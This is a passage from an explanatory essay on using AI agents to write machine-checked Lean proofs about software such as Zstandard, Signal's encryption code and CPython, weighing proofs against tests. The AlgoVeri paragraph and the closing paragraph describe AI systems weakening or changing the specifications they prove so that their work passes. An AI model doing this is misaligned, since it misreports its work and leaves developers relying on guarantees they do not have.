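| 8 | 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2 to 3 |

Each of the 16 states appears exactly once in the last column, so a compressor that has to write B and then reach a particular state always has exactly one B state to use.

Langley's theorem shows that every table the program successfully builds has the right size and the right number of states for each symbol. It also shows that every next state exists and that each symbol's states lead to every possible next state in exactly one way. A fast decompressor depends on these facts, but in most languages a programmer could only record them in a comment.

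According to ImperialViolet, several language models could prove all this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to rewrite some of Langley's code to make it easier to reason about. Langley then confirmed that the proofs compiled and contained no `sorry`.

The four facts still don't determine the table. Suppose the program swapped the last two rows' ranges, so that state 11 led to states 2 and 3 and state 15 led to states 0 and 1. All four facts would remain true, but the decompressor would misread files written by an ordinary Zstandard program. The standard provides three sample tables, which Langley used to test the program against the real format. These tests would probably reveal a systematic mistake of this kind. The proof excludes certain faults in all other cases.

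### Fast code with a proof

Langley's decompressor is about ten times slower than the standard Zstandard program. Lean is a high-level language, and code that is easy to reason about is often slow. Langley also tried to prove that small pieces of fast assembly code agree with their Lean versions, but succeeded only with tiny functions.

By the end of the year, others had taken the same idea much further. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models. Its developers start from Lean specifications of each algorithm and each processor's instructions. The models write assembly code for six processor families and prove that it computes the right result. They also prove that its running time doesn't depend on the secret key, which addresses the timing leak de Moura warned about.

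*FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes a program that AI agents wrote to print the sequence from a children's counting game, in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3, "Buzz" replaces multiples of 5, and "FizzBuzz" replaces multiples of both. Programmers have competed for years to print this sequence as fast as possible. The agents' 1,053 lines of assembly code printed 334 gigabytes a second on the slowest run, compared with a human record of 224. One Lean theorem covers every byte the program prints, on up to 64 threads. The agents could freely try intricate optimisations because a version that printed the wrong output would have no proof. The speed was measured, not proved, and would differ on another machine.

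### From ten years to a few weeks

Before AI, few programs had proofs, mainly because proofs took so much work. The standard example is seL4, a verified operating system core. Langley cites its developers' report that they spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C.

Machine-checked proofs now take much less work to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures, producing over 100,000 lines of proof in weeks. Textbook algorithms are the easiest case, because their specifications are short and well known. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed a person to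 guide it.

In the largest example, Google DeepMind announced proofs in November 2026 about the code that encrypts messages in Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how people guided one AI agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The results include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The project took four weeks, according to a Wired report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). It found no new flaws. When the researchers tried older versions of the code with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and the proofs failed, which is good evidence that the specifications are strict enough to rule out at least some real flaws.

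The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. Axiom's classification of finite simple groups had one for every 7,700. The comparison is a little unfair to software, because the 26,000 lines include a description of how the processor works, which other projects can reuse. But they also include definitions of secrecy and authentication, and somebody has to judge whether these match what Signal's users expect.

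The proofs also cover only a small test program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one chats, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what they leave out, any of which an attacker could target: group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation, and side channels, such as clues from timing.

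DeepMind's agents worked on compiled machine code, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler. The security company Zellic took the same approach with ordinary Linux programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers everything a small program does when it runs, including the standard C library built into it. The alternative is to translate the source code into Lean. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes doing this for cryptographic code in Rust, with AI systems supplying the proofs. This approach is easier to follow, but anyone relying on the result has to trust both the translation and the compiler.

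Benchmarks for AI coding have begun to include this kind of work. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the task as producing a program, its specification, and a proof that the program meets the specification. This is far more demanding than passing hidden tests, but a system that writes all three can make the proof easier by changing what it proves. It can replace a complicated program with a simple one and verify that, which doesn't help if the bugs were in the complicated parts. Or it can prove only that the answer is right whenever the program finishes, which is true even of a program that never finishes. As with the mismatched statements in OpenAI's October papers, someone has to compare what the system proved with what they asked for.

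### Programs that are their own specification

Some programs are much easier to specify than others. Fountoulakis and colleagues list three conditions from earlier work, any of which helps: an authoritative document defines what the program should do, a stable interface limits what it has to handle, or an existing program shows how it should behave. Zlib is an especially strong candidate for proof because it meets all three. The format has a published standard, a zlib program takes bytes and returns bytes, and there is a C library to compare it with.

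Numerical software also meets these conditions, and Fountoulakis and colleagues show that testing can still be very unreliable there. They examined the five leading entries in a 2026 competition to write fast code for QR factorisation, a standard way of splitting a matrix into two simpler ones. An answer is acceptable if it satisfies two inequalities that limit the rounding errors. All five programs passed every test in the competition. The winner failed 155 of 1,050 further tests from the same generator, and the other four each failed at least three. The organisers' slower baseline program passed all 1,050. Four of the five entries contained special code that recognised the kinds of matrix the generator produces.

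A proven error bound would cover every matrix that meets its assumptions, but such proofs need a library of results about rounding, and little of that library exists. Only 13 of Mathlib's roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas concern numerical methods, so Fountoulakis and colleagues have started their own library.

The programming language Python is harder, because it has no precise definition. Nearly all Python code is run by a program called CPython, and Andrews and Zhang (2026) explain in *Formalizing CPython* that in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. They had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line, and test each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything. A second agent then reviewed the result. By November 2026 they had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython.

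The work led to 418 bug reports, even though a faithful copy of a program has the same bugs and proving that the copy matches would not reveal them. The bugs came to light because an agent that has to prove what a function does must account for every odd case, such as a number one larger than the code was written for. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory, which anyone would call faults. For the others, somebody had to judge that Python's behavior was wrong.

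An ordinary website has even less of a specification to prove code against. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site written entirely in Lean. The article jokingly imitates a mathematics paper. It first defines a RealWorld implementation as any program that passes two test suites, then proves that one exists in Lean by building it. The definition is accurate, because nobody has written down what the site must do beyond those tests. The author proved only a few facts about the code.

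RealWorld is an exercise, so its tests stay the same. The owner of a real site, however, may discover that half the customers give up at the third question on a form, and remove that question. The owner could not have specified the right number of questions beforehand, because it was learned by watching people use the site. In the survey that Hill cited in 1979, changes of this kind took more maintenance time than debugging.

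But some requirements stay fixed while the rest of a site changes. One customer should never see another's orders, and a single purchase should never lead to two charges. According to de Moura, Amazon has verified Cedar, a component that decides who may do what in an application. A developer can redesign every page of a site without changing a component like that.

### How much software to prove

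De Moura wants to rebuild the foundations of modern software with proofs, starting with cryptography, compression, databases, compilers, and the code that reads common file formats. Much other software depends on these, and most of them have stable specifications. He also expects proof to take so little work that most projects where bugs are expensive will use it.

De Moura argues that proofs combine better than tests. Two components that each pass their tests may fail when combined, because one may make a false assumption about the other. If both are proved correct against a shared specification, he argues, the combination is correct as well. This holds if the specification really is shared, which Heiser doubted in the case of seL4 and CompCert. The zlib program combined verified compression code with an unverified archive reader, and the archive reader failed.

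De Moura agrees that tests are useful alongside proofs, and for some jobs only tests work well. If an AI agent has spent a day failing to prove a theorem about a program, the theorem may be false or the agent may have missed an idea. A test that finds one input with the wrong output shows within a second that the theorem is false. Langley describes spending many hours on a proof before realising that the goal was false, and a few random tests at the start might have saved those hours. Tests can also measure speed on a real processor.

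The two methods work well together where full proof is still too hard. Developers can verify a simple version of a component, write a fast version separately, and compare their outputs on millions of random inputs. The fast version is then only tested, but it is tested against a program that has been proved correct. This is weaker than the equivalence proof that Claude had begun for zlib, but developers can already use it for code too complicated for such a proof.

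The 1979 objection that a proof may not survive a change to the program also matters much less if an agent can prove a fact like Langley's again in 20 minutes. Langley warns that the effort may grow quickly in larger systems, where a change to one precise type can force changes in everything that uses it. A developer whose users want something new each week may still find it worthwhile, after every change, to have an agent prove that the program never reads outside a list or shows one customer's orders to another. The developer would have to write down those requirements once, and check that the agent hadn't weakened them to make the new version pass.
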